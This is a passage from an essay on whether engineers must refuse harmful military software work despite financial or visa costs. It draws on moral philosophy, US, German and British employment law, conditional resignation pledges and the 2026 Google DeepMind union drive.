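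The privilege objection is that a duty to refuse is unfair or hollow because only people with money and options can meet it. People who raise it may mean that a high cost removes the duty, or that the duty remains but the cost excuses those who fail to meet it. They may instead mean that praising refusers rewards wealth, or that people who can afford to leave pass the harmful work to people who can't. Each of these claims could be true without the others. Marcotte's colleagues may have needed no excuse, since most of 18F's work was useful. The objection matters more on a team that writes targeting software.

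### Can a high cost remove the duty?

Philosophers call this the problem of demandingness, which Thomas Hurka surveys in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives*. In Peter Singer's example, a passer-by can save a child drowning in a pond but would get their clothes dirty. Nearly everyone thinks the passer-by must do it, and Singer argues that similar reasoning obliges well-off people to give a lot to famine relief. In 1982, Samuel Scheffler proposed limiting such demands by letting people give their own interests more weight than other people's, perhaps up to ten times as much. Shelly Kagan replied that nobody has adequately justified such an allowance.

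That debate is mostly about helping people. An engineer who refuses to write targeting software is trying not to contribute to harm, and people are usually morally required to sacrifice more to avoid harming others than to help them. For example, a person may not kill a stranger to avoid losing both legs, even though they would not have to give up both legs to save a stranger.

In *Responding to Global Poverty*, Barry and Øverland use "required cost" for the most that a duty can ask someone to bear. If meeting the duty would cost more, the person no longer has to meet it. They argue that people must accept only a moderate cost to help a stranger in severe need, but far more to avoid doing harm. Enabling harm, for instance by giving someone else the means to do it, falls between the two. Most engineers on military projects are in this middle group.

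Barry and Øverland also consider people who know that their contribution makes no difference to whether the harm occurs. They think such people owe less than those who do make a difference, but much more than people who have no part in the harm. So an engineer whom the company could easily replace still has a duty to refuse, though a weaker one.

This reasoning sets a minimum. If she would have to give up a month's pay to save a stranger from drowning, she must give up at least that much to avoid supplying the means to kill one. It is much harder to set a maximum. Hurka describes three views:

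- Costs to oneself count against every duty, but duties not to harm are stronger and so usually win. Suppose killing an innocent person is permissible only if it saves 100 others, and people may count their own life as ten. Then saving one's own life never justifies the killing, though it might tip a close case.
- Costs to oneself never count against a duty such as the duty not to kill. Judith Jarvis Thomson and Victor Tadros have defended versions of this view.
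- They count against some of these duties only. A person might be allowed to turn a runaway trolley away from herself and towards a bystander, but not to stop it by throwing someone in front of it.

Defenders of the second and third views need to explain why a cost that matters so much to the duty to help should matter less, or not at all, to the duty not to harm. The first view avoids that problem but makes the answer depend on weights that nobody knows. On all three views, losing a few months' salary is a poor justification for directly helping to kill innocent people. A high cost could more plausibly remove the duty when an engineer's contribution is distant or the harm is less serious.

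### Doing wrong with an excuse

*Being Fully Excused* explains that philosophers since J. L. Austin's essay "A Plea for Excuses" have distinguished two defences against blame. Someone with a justification did nothing wrong, while someone with an excuse did wrong but deserves less blame for it, or none.

*Excuse, justification and collapse* (2024) gives the example of a mobster who threatens to slash a witness's face unless the witness lies in court. A legislature could reasonably decide that the lie is still wrong, because the attack might never happen and the witness could have gone to the police. It could also decide not to punish the witness, because many people would have given in.

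A witness under threat might be too frightened to think, but an engineer who stays because of a mortgage usually knows exactly what he is doing. In *Culpability, Excuse, and the ‘Ill Will’ Condition*, Baron discusses Gideon Rosen's account of people who give in to threats calmly, and so can't be excused by panic. Rosen holds that an act deserves blame only if it shows ill will, which in a case like this would mean caring too little about the people it hurts.

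This suggests a test for engineers who say they can't afford to leave. Someone who cares enough about the victims will be trying to make leaving affordable, perhaps by applying for other jobs, spending less or asking for different tasks. Chris Given stayed at the US Digital Service, 18F's sister organisation, in 2017. In a tweet quoted by FedScoop, he wrote that he began each day knowing he might have to quit before it ended. An engineer who has stopped looking for a way out has a weaker excuse than one who is still looking, even if their mortgages are the same size.

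Criminal law is much stricter about financial pressure. According to *§ 23.01 General Principles*, a chapter on duress in US law, the defence normally requires a threat of death or serious injury, and economic hardship is not enough. In a Minnesota case, a police informant lied at a drug dealer's trial after armed men threatened him and someone nearly ran him over. The court rejected his duress defence because he was in no immediate danger while he testified.

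Courts need rules that are hard to abuse, since almost any defendant could claim to have needed the money. Colleagues and friends know more about a person's circumstances and can make finer judgments. Even courts have disagreed about how much pressure excuses someone. After the Second World War, American judges at Nuremberg tried German industrialists who had used forced labour. The industrialists said the Nazi government would have punished them for refusing. The Flick tribunal partly accepted this defence, as the Krupp judgment in the Mazal Library notes, but the Krupp tribunal rejected it entirely, according to Vanderbilt University.

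One legal argument for leniency also applies outside court. According to the commentary on the Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal law, the law is hypocritical if it sets a standard that judges would not say they "should and could comply with" (quoted in *§ 23.08. Model Penal Code*). Someone with two years of savings who criticizes an engineer for staying should likewise ask whether they would have quit with two months of savings and a family to support.

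It can be hard to tell an excuse from a justification. If refusing to write targeting software would ruin an engineer, we could excuse her for writing it, or we could say that writing it is permissible for anyone in her position. *Excuse, justification and collapse* argues that nobody is likely to rule out such redescriptions in ethics without first settling what makes acts wrong. But the choice matters in practice, because lawyers often hold that other people may help with a justified act but not with one that is merely excused. On that view, a colleague who could safely refuse may help the engineer finish the software if she is justified in writing it, but should help her get out of the task if she only has an excuse.

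### Real duties that are also unfair

The legal philosopher Sophia Moreau argues in *Objectionable Obligations* that an unfair duty can still be a real one. Some people who call an engineer's duty unfair assume otherwise. Many societies unfairly leave women to do most of the work of caring for children and elderly relatives. A woman has good reason to complain about having this obligation, but she still may not walk out on a father who can't safely be left alone.

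For Moreau, the complaint must come from some injustice or wrongdoing behind the obligation, not just from a heavy burden. Her examples include rescue workers who face constant danger because a railway company laid its tracks negligently. Engineers may be in a similar position when their company takes on a wrongful contract and so forces them to choose between their consciences and their salaries. A worker on a visa has a further complaint if it is unjust to tie her right to live in a country to her job.

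Moreau argues that people who share responsibility for the injustice are badly placed to blame those who fail to meet the obligation. An executive who signed the contract therefore can't reproach the visa worker for working on it. The worker's complaint may also entitle her to compensation and give other people a duty to change the conditions that put her in this position, but it doesn't make the work harmless.

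The comparison with caring for a parent is imperfect because the father needs his daughter, whereas the people an army bombs may be no safer if one engineer refuses. But an engineer can have a duty not to contribute to harm she can't prevent, so Moreau's main point still applies. The unfairness of that duty gives her a claim on other people, but it doesn't permit her to do the work.

### Does praising refusers reward wealth?

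The cost of quitting sometimes excuses those who stay. When Kunin resigned, he had been at 18F for three and a half years, and most jobs there lasted no more than four, so he probably gave up only a few months' work. Reporters are also more likely to notice a person with a senior title and a well-written essay than someone who quietly turns down a contract and struggles to pay the rent.

Franz Jägerstätter was an Austrian farmer with little money. He had a wife and three small daughters when the German army called him up in 1943. He refused to fight in a war he thought unjust, although his bishop had told him to think of his family. The authorities beheaded him that August. His widow did not receive a pension until 1950, and few people knew of him before the American sociologist Gordon Zahn published a book about him in 1964.

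Jägerstätter's case shows that refusal isn't possible only for people with money, but it doesn't show that everyone in his position had to refuse. Many people would call his refusal heroic because they think it went beyond what could be morally required, and his daughters suffered for it without having chosen to. But on the view that harm to oneself never counts against the duty not to kill, he did only what he had to do.

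Someone who sees that work is wrong and declines it can deserve credit for that, however little they gave up, and more credit if they gave up a lot. If the US citizen with $240,000 in savings quits and spends $48,000 before finding another job, he deserves credit for refusing and a little more for losing a fifth of his savings. A colleague with no savings who asks for a transfer, knowing that her manager may hold it against her, may have taken a larger risk without anyone hearing about it.

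None of this gives the citizen a reason to keep working on a harmful project. Even if refusing is easy for him and brings him undeserved admiration, he can refuse and say how easy it was. Marcotte did much the same when he described his own advantages.

### Who gets the work afterwards

Suppose an engineer who is a U.S. citizen refuses to write a targeting classifier, and his manager gives the task to a teammate on an H-1B work visa, who would have at most 60 days to find a new sponsor if she lost her job. She now faces the same choice with much more to lose. Experiments on who accepts harmful jobs also suggest that the people left doing them may take less care to limit the damage.

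The citizen's refusal has made his teammate's life harder, but that doesn't mean he should have written the classifier. The people living in the target buildings would be no safer if he had. He would have spared her a hard decision by doing the wrong thing himself, and the manager would still be responsible for offering that choice. He should instead try to stop the manager from giving her the task, or help her turn it down.

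Snow makes a different point about federal employees. If financially secure staff at a benefits office resign over a policy elsewhere in government, people may not get their payments. That is a reason for staff to stay in useful work regardless of their savings, but it doesn't justify staying to do the harmful part.

### High salaries and golden handcuffs

The philosopher Vanessa Carbonell argues in *Differential Demands* that even ordinary morality asks much more of some people than of others, depending on their resources, relationships, knowledge and circumstances. This makes the privilege objection awkward for well-paid engineers, because if a lack of money excuses people who stay, it doesn't excuse those who have plenty. They may easily meet a duty that is hard for most people.

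Carbonell also describes a "sacrifice hazard", a situation in which a person is suddenly morally required to make a huge sacrifice that she could not foresee. An engineer may be in one if she joined a company to build translation software, bought a house, and then learned that an army was using her work to choose targets. She didn't knowingly accept this risk when she took the job.

Other engineers have partly created their own difficulty. "Golden handcuffs" are rewards, such as unvested shares, that make a job expensive to leave, and some people make leaving even harder by borrowing against their expected income. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 40.00 Duress*, people cannot use duress as a defence if they intentionally or recklessly put themselves in a situation where coercion was probable. By analogy, an engineer who learns that his project is harmful and then takes on a larger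 mortgage has a poor excuse for staying to pay it. He would have a better one if he had borrowed the same amount before any hint of military work.

Past inaction can also weaken an engineer's excuse for staying. Barry and Øverland (2014) argue in *The Implications of Failing to Assist* that a person who fails to help someone in need may later have to make a much greater sacrifice to help that same person. If this extends to refusing harmful work, an engineer who ignored several chances to leave when he had little to lose can't use what he would lose now as an excuse. The harm he contributed to in the meantime weakens his excuse further, since he may also owe something to the victims.

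Hurka discusses the opposite case, in which people who have already sacrificed a great deal may have to do less in future. An engineer who lost one job for refusing surveillance work and used up her savings might have more reason to accept a doubtful project the next time. This is plausible if her work would contribute only remotely to harm, but it is hard to believe that a past sacrifice could give anyone the right to help kill innocent people.

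Choosing a job with known risks doesn't always remove a person's complaint. The visa worker knew her residence would depend on her employer, but Moreau points out that we don't usually think choice cancels a complaint about unjust conditions, especially when people had few good alternatives. The visa worker's choice also differs from the mortgage holder's, because she could not have worked in the country at all without accepting a condition like this.

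### What secure workers owe insecure ones

If Barry and Øverland are right, people must make at least a moderate sacrifice to help someone in serious need. The citizen has stronger reasons than most strangers to help his teammate, because his refusal may have left her with the task and he may know her well. He doesn't owe her all his savings, but he can help in several ways that require less sacrifice.

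The citizen could refuse first, and openly. The manager would then direct any anger at someone who can live without the job, and would learn that the problem is the project, not one junior employee. The citizen might object that everyone on the team shares the duty, so nobody should have to do more than a fair share. The philosopher Liam Murphy defends a similar principle for charity, that each person need give only what they would owe if everyone else gave too. Critics reply with a case in which two people could save a life for $10 each and one won't pay. The other could still save the life by paying $20, but Murphy's principle doesn't require it, which seems wrong. Murphy was also writing about helping people, and nobody may go on contributing to a serious harm just because a colleague hasn't stopped yet.

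Money would help some colleagues much more than others. If the citizen gave away $20,000, his savings would last 27.5 months instead of 30. A colleague with $10,000 who spends $5,000 a month could then last six months instead of two, which might be long enough to find another job. The same gift would pay the H-1B worker's living costs for four more months, but it wouldn't extend her legal stay. A loan might be fairer to the citizen, though debt would make it harder for a colleague to refuse the next harmful project.

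The H-1B worker mainly needs another sponsor before her manager makes her choose between doing the work and losing her job. A senior colleague could recommend her to companies that sponsor visas, call former colleagues for her, and promise a reference in case her manager won't give one. He should ask her first, because telling other people about her objections could lead to the dismissal she fears.

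Seniority may help even more than money. A technical lead can often decide who gets which task, or make it a rule that only volunteers work on military projects. He can describe a reassignment as a routine staffing decision, so that an engineer who objects never has to explain why to anyone who could fire her. This protection may end the day he leaves, so a lead who expects to leave within a month should first get the rule in writing or move her to another team.

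### The two workers

Suppose both workers write the classifier that marks buildings for an army to bomb, that they have good evidence it is helping to kill civilians in their homes, and that their managers won't change it. The citizen should stop, and he has no justification and very little excuse for continuing. He can live on his savings for 30 months, and even if he gave his own interests ten times their normal weight, a long job search would not outweigh the lives at risk. His unvested shares are a reward for staying, so they can't justify the work he would have to do to earn them.

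The H-1B worker could have to leave the country within about two months of quitting, or sooner if the government refuses her the grace period. She should start with the least risky step, such as asking for another task without giving her reasons, while looking urgently for a new sponsor. If she keeps writing the classifier during those weeks, it makes more sense to say that she has an excuse than that she has no duty to stop. She still has a strong reason to get out, and if she later meets a family the army bombed and explains why she couldn't leave, she would be asking them to understand, not claiming that she had done nothing wrong. One could answer that the threat of such a loss suspends her duty until she gets an offer. On either account, she should keep looking, and she has no excuse if she is still there two years later because she turned down a sponsor who paid less.

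If their manager asks the citizen and the H-1B worker to answer night calls when the targeting system fails, the citizen should still decline, but the H-1B worker may not have to. She would be contributing less than the engineer who wrote the classifier and, if someone else would take the calls within minutes, might make no difference to the bombing. Losing her residence could then be more than the duty to refuse requires of her, and she would need no excuse for staying.

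People disagree most when refusing would seriously harm a third person. If the H-1B worker writes the classifier while her son is having medical treatment that he couldn't get in her home country, many people would say that no parent has to give that up, and would think less of one who did. Others would point out that the children in the target buildings have parents too, and that she is helping to kill them. She must refuse at once if harm to oneself and one's family never counts against a duty not to help kill. If it does count, her son's treatment might justify a few more weeks of work while she looks for a sponsor, but only if her part in the killing is small enough, and philosophers have no agreed way to measure that.

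## Can law or collective action let engineers refuse without losing their jobs?

If engineers could refuse harmful work without losing their jobs, they would not need savings to refuse or have to justify staying. Few laws give them that protection. American law mostly protects people who refuse illegal work or report a danger, and building software for an army is usually legal. German and British law give more weight to conscience, but employers in both countries can still sometimes dismiss people who refuse. Engineers may get further by acting together, and staff at Google DeepMind in London are trying to win a right to refuse through a union.

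### The doctor who refused to develop a medicine

Most Americans work under at-will employment, which lets either side end the job at any time for any reason the law does not forbid. Only Montana requires employers to have good cause to fire someone who has finished a probation period. In other states, an engineer fired for refusing a task has to find a law or legal doctrine that forbids her employer's reason.

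Courts in most states recognise a public policy exception, which bars employers from dismissing someone for a reason that defeats an important public policy, such as the person's refusal to lie under oath. In *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical* (1980), the New Jersey Supreme Court considered whether the exception also covers refusals based on a professional's conscience.

Grace Pierce was a doctor who directed medical research at Ortho, a drug company. In 1975 her team was developing a liquid medicine for diarrhoea in infants, children and old people. It contained 44 times the concentration of saccharin that regulators allowed in a diet soft drink, and some scientists suspected that saccharin caused cancer. The whole team at first thought the formula unsuitable. When managers decided to go ahead with it, her colleagues gave way, but Pierce refused, citing the Hippocratic oath. Ortho took her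 off the project. She believed the company had demoted her, so she resigned and sued.

The court agreed with her in principle, holding that employees can sue if their dismissal violates a clear mandate of public policy, which can come from statutes, regulations, court decisions and sometimes a professional code of ethics. But Pierce lost because nobody was in immediate danger, since Ortho could not test the medicine on people until the Food and Drug Administration had reviewed its plans, and because the judges did not think the oath clearly forbade research at that stage. They distinguished a profession's recognised ethics from an individual's morals, and feared chaos if any one researcher could decide, on grounds of conscience, whether a project continued.

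An engineer who refused to work on a targeting system would probably lose her case for the same reason. She could cite ACM's code, which makes a professional's own judgment the final guide on whether to take an assignment, but a court may well see that as personal morality rather than a clear mandate. Her employer could also answer that Congress funded the system, which makes it hard to argue that public policy forbids it.

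Some states have since passed laws that explicitly protect employees who refuse certain work. New Jersey's Conscientious Employee Protection Act of 1986 covers employees who refuse to take part in something they reasonably believe is illegal, fraudulent or contrary to a clear mandate of public policy on health, safety or the environment. California's Labor Code protects employees who refuse to take part in breaking the law. Either law would help an engineer who refused her manager's order to falsify a safety test. To use either one to refuse work on a military contract, she would need evidence that the work was unlawful, for instance that it assisted war crimes, and armies keep most such evidence secret.

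California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced AI models from punishing covered employees who disclose a catastrophic danger, or a breach of the act, to the authorities or to someone inside the company who can investigate. It covers only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher could therefore report a dangerous model and keep her job, but the act gives her no right to stop working on that model. It also offers almost no protection to an engineer who objects to a lawful Pentagon contract, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government.

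### Religious objectors

American law gives engineers more protection when they refuse work on religious grounds. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 requires employers to accommodate workers' religious practices unless that would cause undue hardship, and in *Groff v. DeJoy* (2023) the Supreme Court ruled that a hardship is undue only if it places a substantial burden on the business. Federal guidelines extend this protection to moral beliefs held as strongly as traditional religious ones, but not to political opinions. A Quaker engineer who opposes all war may therefore have a good claim to a transfer, while a colleague who refuses the same task only because of what one government is doing probably has none.

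Workers who quit for religious reasons may also receive unemployment benefits, which people who leave voluntarily usually can't. Eddie Thomas, a Jehovah's Witness in Indiana, worked at a foundry until his employer moved him to a department that made turrets for tanks. Every department he could have transferred to also made weapons, so he quit. The state refused him benefits. In *Thomas v. Review Board* (1981), the Supreme Court ruled that this violated his freedom of religion, even though another Witness at the plant saw nothing wrong with the work.

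### Protests about what a customer does

The National Labor Relations Act protects most private-sector employees in the United States who act together to improve their pay or conditions, whether or not they belong to a union. It excludes supervisors, who may include some technical leads. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court accepted that the protection can cover campaigns about matters beyond the employees' own workplace, but said it ends when the link to their interests as employees becomes too weak.

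A letter that says only that Google should not help to target air strikes is probably not protected, because it concerns people the army might bomb and not the signers' jobs. Employees have a better chance of protection if they write that nobody hired to build translation software should have to work on targeting, because that concerns their own duties. The same group could send either letter, so its protection may depend largely on the wording.

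The act does not protect every method of pursuing a protected cause. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces it, has long held that employees may strike but may not stay at work on full pay while refusing the parts of the job they dislike, which it calls a partial strike. Refusing a single task on grounds of conscience looks very much like a partial strike, so an engineer may be safer walking out altogether than declining to write one classifier.

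US law also limits unions' power to refuse work for political reasons. In 1980, after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, the American dockworkers' union told its members not to handle Soviet cargo. An importer of Russian wood sued, and in *International Longshoremen's Association v. Allied International* (1982) the Supreme Court held that the refusal was an illegal secondary boycott, meaning pressure on one business to make it stop dealing with another. The court found no exception for political boycotts, even though the union's members gained nothing from this one. A software union that told its members to stop serving an army might face the same objection.

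### Conscience in German and British law

The German Federal Labour Court took a very different position from *Pierce* on similar facts. A drug company dismissed doctors who refused to work on an anti-vomiting drug. The company had noted that the drug might sell well in a nuclear war because it could help soldiers with radiation sickness carry on longer. The doctors thought the drug would make such a war seem easier to fight.

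The court held on 24 May 1989 (2 AZR 285/88) that employers must take an employee's conscience into account when assigning work, because Germany's constitution protects freedom of conscience. Judges should not ask whether the employee's moral view is correct, but the employee has to explain the conflict and show that it is serious. A court then weighs the conflict against the employer's needs. It considers whether the employee should have expected such work when signing the contract, whether the business needs this particular employee to do it, and whether similar conflicts are likely to recur.

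The court sent the dispute back to a lower court for more findings, so the doctors did not win outright. An employer may still dismiss someone for whom it has no other suitable work. The court confirmed this approach in 2011, in the case of a Muslim shop worker who refused to stack bottles of alcohol. But the German test would help many of the engineers in the cases above. Ibtihal Aboussad joined Microsoft's AI group to work on accessibility and translation, and a company that size has plenty of other transcription work. An engineer who took a job at a missile manufacturer would have a much weaker case.

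In Britain, the Equality Act 2010 forbids discrimination over religion or philosophical belief. *Grainger v Nicholson* (2009), in which an employee relied on his convictions about climate change, set the test for a protected philosophical belief. The belief must be genuine, serious and coherent, concern a weighty aspect of human life, deserve respect in a democratic society, and be more than an opinion based on the information available at the time. Pacifism probably qualifies, because the European Commission of Human Rights accepted it as a belief in 1978, but the view that Google should not have signed a particular contract looks more like an opinion.

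An employer may still be able to require work that conflicts with an employee's protected belief. Lillian Ladele, a registrar in London, refused to conduct civil partnerships for same-sex couples because of her Christian beliefs. The Court of Appeal ruled against her in 2009 because her employer was entitled to insist that all its registrars serve everyone equally, and the European Court of Human Rights rejected her complaint in 2013. A pacifist engineer would not be turning away members of the public, so her employer would need some other justification for making her do military work, and would have trouble finding one if a willing colleague were available.

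### Ten engineers and a pledge

Engineers who refuse without legal protection can still protect each other if enough of them act at once. Suppose ten engineers on a military project are hard to replace, and the company would drop the contract only if six of them left. Each would give up her job to end the contract, but none will leave unless she is sure that at least five others will, because otherwise she would lose her salary and the project would continue.

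This is an assurance problem, a situation in which each person would act if sure that enough others would, and so nobody moves first. The table shows how much confidence each engineer needs, if she thinks her nine colleagues will decide independently:

| Her estimate of the chance that each colleague leaves | Chance that at least five of the nine leave |
|---|---|
| 40% | 27% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 73% |
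| 70% | 90% |
| 80% | 98% |

Even if an engineer thinks each colleague is more likely than not to resign, she may run a large risk of resigning for nothing. Her colleagues are making the same calculation about her, so her hesitation gives them a reason to hesitate too. All ten may therefore stay, even though they would rather have left together.

A conditional pledge protects engineers from having to resign alone. Suppose each of ten engineers signs a promise to resign on 1 March if at least five of the others sign too. A lawyer they all trust holds the signatures and reveals the names only if six or more sign. If fewer sign, nobody has to resign and the company never learns who signed. Signing is therefore safe for anyone willing to resign alongside five others. If all ten sign, the company may give in when it sees the list, and then nobody has to resign.

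Courts are unlikely to enforce the pledge, so it depends on signers choosing to keep it. If only the minimum of six sign and each has an 80% chance of resigning, the chance that all six do is 26%. If all ten sign, the chance that at least six resign is 97%. Organisers should therefore keep collecting signatures after they reach the minimum.

The company can defeat the pledge by paying five of the ten engineers a retention bonus for promising to stay. At most five can then leave, which is too few to threaten the contract. At $500,000 each, the bonuses would cost $2.5 million, which is little compared with a contract worth hundreds of millions. The other five engineers get nothing and stay as well, because none of them can now be sure that five others would leave too.

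The last of the five bonuses decides the outcome, so whoever holds out for it could demand far more than $500,000. To avoid that, the company can offer the money to the first five who accept. An engineer who expects her colleagues to take it has little reason to refuse, since the pledge would fail anyway and she would miss the bonus. In general, a company must pay enough engineers to leave the number still willing to quit one short of the minimum. If six departures would still end the contract, it would have to pay nine engineers if fourteen were willing to leave, but only one if six were.

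Secrecy helps the engineers here too, because a company that doesn't know who has signed may waste bonuses on people who never meant to leave. The pledge could also include a promise to turn down any bonus, though that promise is no easier to enforce than the promise to resign.

### What organisers have found

Real groups of employees have trouble getting this far. *The Future of Tech Labor* (Sum, Konvicka and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 44 people who had organised technology workers at 28 American workplaces. The interviewees included software engineers, customer support staff, warehouse workers and union employees. The researchers found them through social media, a conference and the Tech Workers Coalition's chat group. Three of the four researchers had worked on union campaigns. The sample can't show how common these experiences are, and it probably leaves out people who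 tried to organise and gave up early.

Most of the campaigns focused on pay and job security, but many organisers also cared about military work, policing and climate change. One data worker realised that their labels might have helped train AI weapons. "I should be allowed to take my data back," they told the researchers. The work was already finished, so refusing could not get the data back.

Several interviewees described something close to the assurance problem. One became more comfortable supporting a union after seeing colleagues support it on the company's chat system. But managers can also use visible support to decide whom to watch. One engineer pointed out that the company's productivity software recorded every keystroke, so managers could search for anyone who had typed the word "union". Organisers who moved to more secure tools found that some colleagues couldn't use them easily,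 or felt distrusted.

Federal law forbids companies to punish people for organising a union, but interviewees doubted that this deterred companies. Under at-will employment, a company can give almost any reason for a dismissal, which makes retaliation hard to prove. Some organisers won back pay, although one said the penalty was nothing compared with what the company earned. Workers on H-1B visas were wary of supporting a union in public.

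Employers can also pay people to leave. At one company, managers who had already made layoffs offered every remaining employee a buyout. Most took it, including the last organisers, and the union dissolved. Some later regretted accepting because they couldn't find work that paid as well. The offer broke up the group much as a retention bonus would, because each person had to decide alone whether to take it.

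The United States also makes it hard to build a union that lasts. Workers usually need to win a majority at each company separately, and foreign colleagues cannot join the group that votes. One organiser thought this exclusion helped managers turn international staff against a campaign, which then failed. The organiser also said investors withdrew the company's funding after the union drive became public. Some unions disappeared when a new owner bought the business and treated the staff as new hires.

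### The union drive at Google DeepMind

British law lets a union compel an employer to bargain with it if enough workers want that. Staff at Google DeepMind's London office are trying to use this law, and they want bargaining to cover which projects they work on.

The campaign began after February 2025, when Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance. That spring, The JC's *Hundreds of Google DeepMind employees trying to obstruct technology deals with Israel*, which summarises a Financial Times report, described "disquiet" among staff about Google's work for the Israeli defence ministry. On 5 May 2026, days after Google's classified Pentagon contract became public, two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite, asked the company to recognise them.

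Only CWU members at DeepMind could vote on whether to seek union recognition, and 98% of those who voted backed the request, according to Beatrice Nolan's *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (2026). Headlines that month wrongly announced that DeepMind's workers had voted to unionise. The union did not publish how many members took part. People who have joined a union can be expected to want it recognised, so the 98% figure is little evidence of what everyone else in the office wants.

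The unions wanted Google to stop the US and Israeli militaries from using its AI, restore the 2018 pledge and set up an independent ethics body. They also asked for "the individual right to refuse to contribute to projects on moral grounds", according to AFP's *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026). This last demand is the most modest, because Google could grant it and keep every contract, and staff who approve of military work could keep doing it.

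Google declined two weeks later, telling AFP that it had rejected a request "to bargain collectively on pay, hours and holiday" (Alliance News, *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*, 2026). It offered talks through Acas, Britain's public conciliation service, and the CWU welcomed them in *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). According to Reuters, this gave the two sides 20 working days to negotiate, which they could extend.

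The talks failed, and on 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the tribunal that decides recognition disputes. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026), a summary of reporting by WIRED, quotes the CWU's John Chadfield as saying that management had treated the meetings as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google replied that it had acted in good faith and had listened to staff both for and against a union.

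Sources differ on how many people the union would represent. Beatrice Nolan and Bot Mutiny give about 1,000, Computer Weekly gives at least 1,000, and *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) gives 1,200. The lower figure may cover only staff in product-focused roles, which is how WIRED described the group, while Steinhorn counts the whole office. The committee will know the exact number because Google has to give it a list of names.

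### How the vote would work

Under *Statutory Recognition*, the committee's guidance for applications made since 30 October 2026, at least 10% of the workers concerned must already belong to the union, so the DeepMind campaign needs 100 to 120 members to qualify. If more than half belong, the committee can normally grant recognition without a ballot. Otherwise it arranges a secret ballot, and the union wins if most of those who vote support it.

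Under older rules, the union also needed yes votes from 40% of the whole group, or 480 of its 1,200 people. Now, if 600 people vote, 301 yes votes are enough. The organisers told Steinhorn they hoped for a turnout above half. A narrow win on a low turnout would be valid, but managers could fairly point out that most staff had not voted for a union.

A secret ballot also eases the assurance problem, because staff don't have to reveal their support to managers and nothing changes for them unless the union wins. Voting resembles signing the conditional pledge, with the committee in the lawyer's place, but it is a smaller commitment because nobody who votes yes has to resign.

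On 1 December Steinhorn reported that the vote would come "soon", but gave no date. If the two sides disagreed about which workers to include, the Central Arbitration Committee's standard time limits would total about 70 working days and allow a ballot as late as the end of February 2027, before any extensions. Some cases take much longer. The CWU applied in May 2025 to represent staff at an Apple shop in Cambridge, and the committee did not rule until June 2026, when its *Recognition Decision* (2026) declared that the union was not entitled to recognition.

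The union could also lose. In November 2026, staff at Rockstar Games rejected a recognition deal days after the company released a widely awaited game (Kerr, 2026, *Rockstar workers vote against union recognition deal*). A union that loses a ballot run by the committee must wait three years before applying again for the same group.

Another union, Prospect, could complicate the application. Google agreed in November to let Prospect recruit in its British offices under a new law on workplace access (Stan, 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*). If Prospect applied to represent some of the same people before the committee accepted the first application, and both sides had enough members, the committee would have to reject both applications.

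### What Google would have to negotiate

According to the staff who spoke to Steinhorn, managers at DeepMind argue that the union could bargain only over pay, hours and holidays, not over which contracts or technologies people work on. They are right about compulsory bargaining, which the *Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992* limits to those three subjects. The unions seem to accept this, since Unite the Union's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK* asks staff to support bargaining over the same three.

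But the act also lets the two sides agree to discuss other matters. Google may choose to negotiate a right to refuse, and the union can try to persuade it to. The union could accept a smaller pay rise in exchange for a conscience clause, or ask for several months' salary for anyone who resigns on moral grounds, which arguably counts as pay. Winning the ballot would give staff regular meetings with managers and something to trade, but it would not in itself give them a right to refuse.

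DeepMind's researchers may have more bargaining power than most. Staff told Steinhorn that the company has made no layoffs in years because they are so hard to replace. They want to organise before Google can say that AI is able to do their jobs. They have few examples to copy, since only 3.7% of Americans in computing and mathematical occupations belong to unions, compared with about 10% of all workers.

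### Research strikes

Beatrice Nolan reports that the campaign has also threatened "research strikes", in which staff would stop working on core products such as Gemini, Google's main AI model. Sofia Liguori, who took part in the union drive before she resigned, told Steinhorn that AI companies "cannot afford strikes" because their systems need constant maintenance, but that the staff were not close to striking.

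A research strike would hurt Google more than a refusal to do military work. Few people at DeepMind may be assigned to the Pentagon contract, but hundreds improve the model that the Pentagon uses. Strikers would lose pay for a time but might keep their jobs, so each would need less assurance than someone who resigns. However, a strike would take effect slowly. If a model comes out a month late, customers may hardly notice, and the military can keep using the previous one.

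British law protects strikers from dismissal only if their union has held a proper ballot and the strike concerns a trade dispute. A trade dispute must relate mainly to matters such as employment terms or the allocation of work. In 1977 a broadcasting union planned to stop the BBC from transmitting the FA Cup final to South Africa, in protest at apartheid. In *BBC v Hearn*, the Court of Appeal ruled that this was not a trade dispute. But Lord Denning suggested that it might have become one if the BBC had refused a union request for a contract term excusing members from such broadcasts.

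DeepMind's staff have asked for almost exactly that, an individual right to refuse, so a strike for it might be lawful. A strike to make Google cancel its Pentagon contract probably would not be. The union can't rely too heavily on this distinction, because Lord Cross warned in a later case that unions can't turn a political quarrel into a trade dispute just by demanding that an employer write it into the contract, and Parliament has since narrowed the definition of a trade dispute. A court would ask what the strike was really about, and the CWU has said publicly that its members want to end military use of Google's AI.

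Staff who do only part of their jobs also risk their pay. British employers may refuse to accept partial work and withhold the whole day's wages, provided they make this clear. An engineer who works on Gemini's mathematics but refuses to work on its image recognition could therefore earn nothing, even for the mathematics.

### Transfers and hardship funds

An employer can let people refuse without any change in the law. Microsoft told staff in 2018 that they could move to other projects if they had ethical concerns, and one company in Widder and colleagues' survey excused everyone from working on military software. A transfer policy costs the employer little, and it protects an engineer who can't afford to resign, including one whose visa depends on her job. But it usually depends on the goodwill of a manager, who may resent the objection and find another reason to dismiss her later. A written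 right, with someone outside her team to decide disputes, would be much safer.

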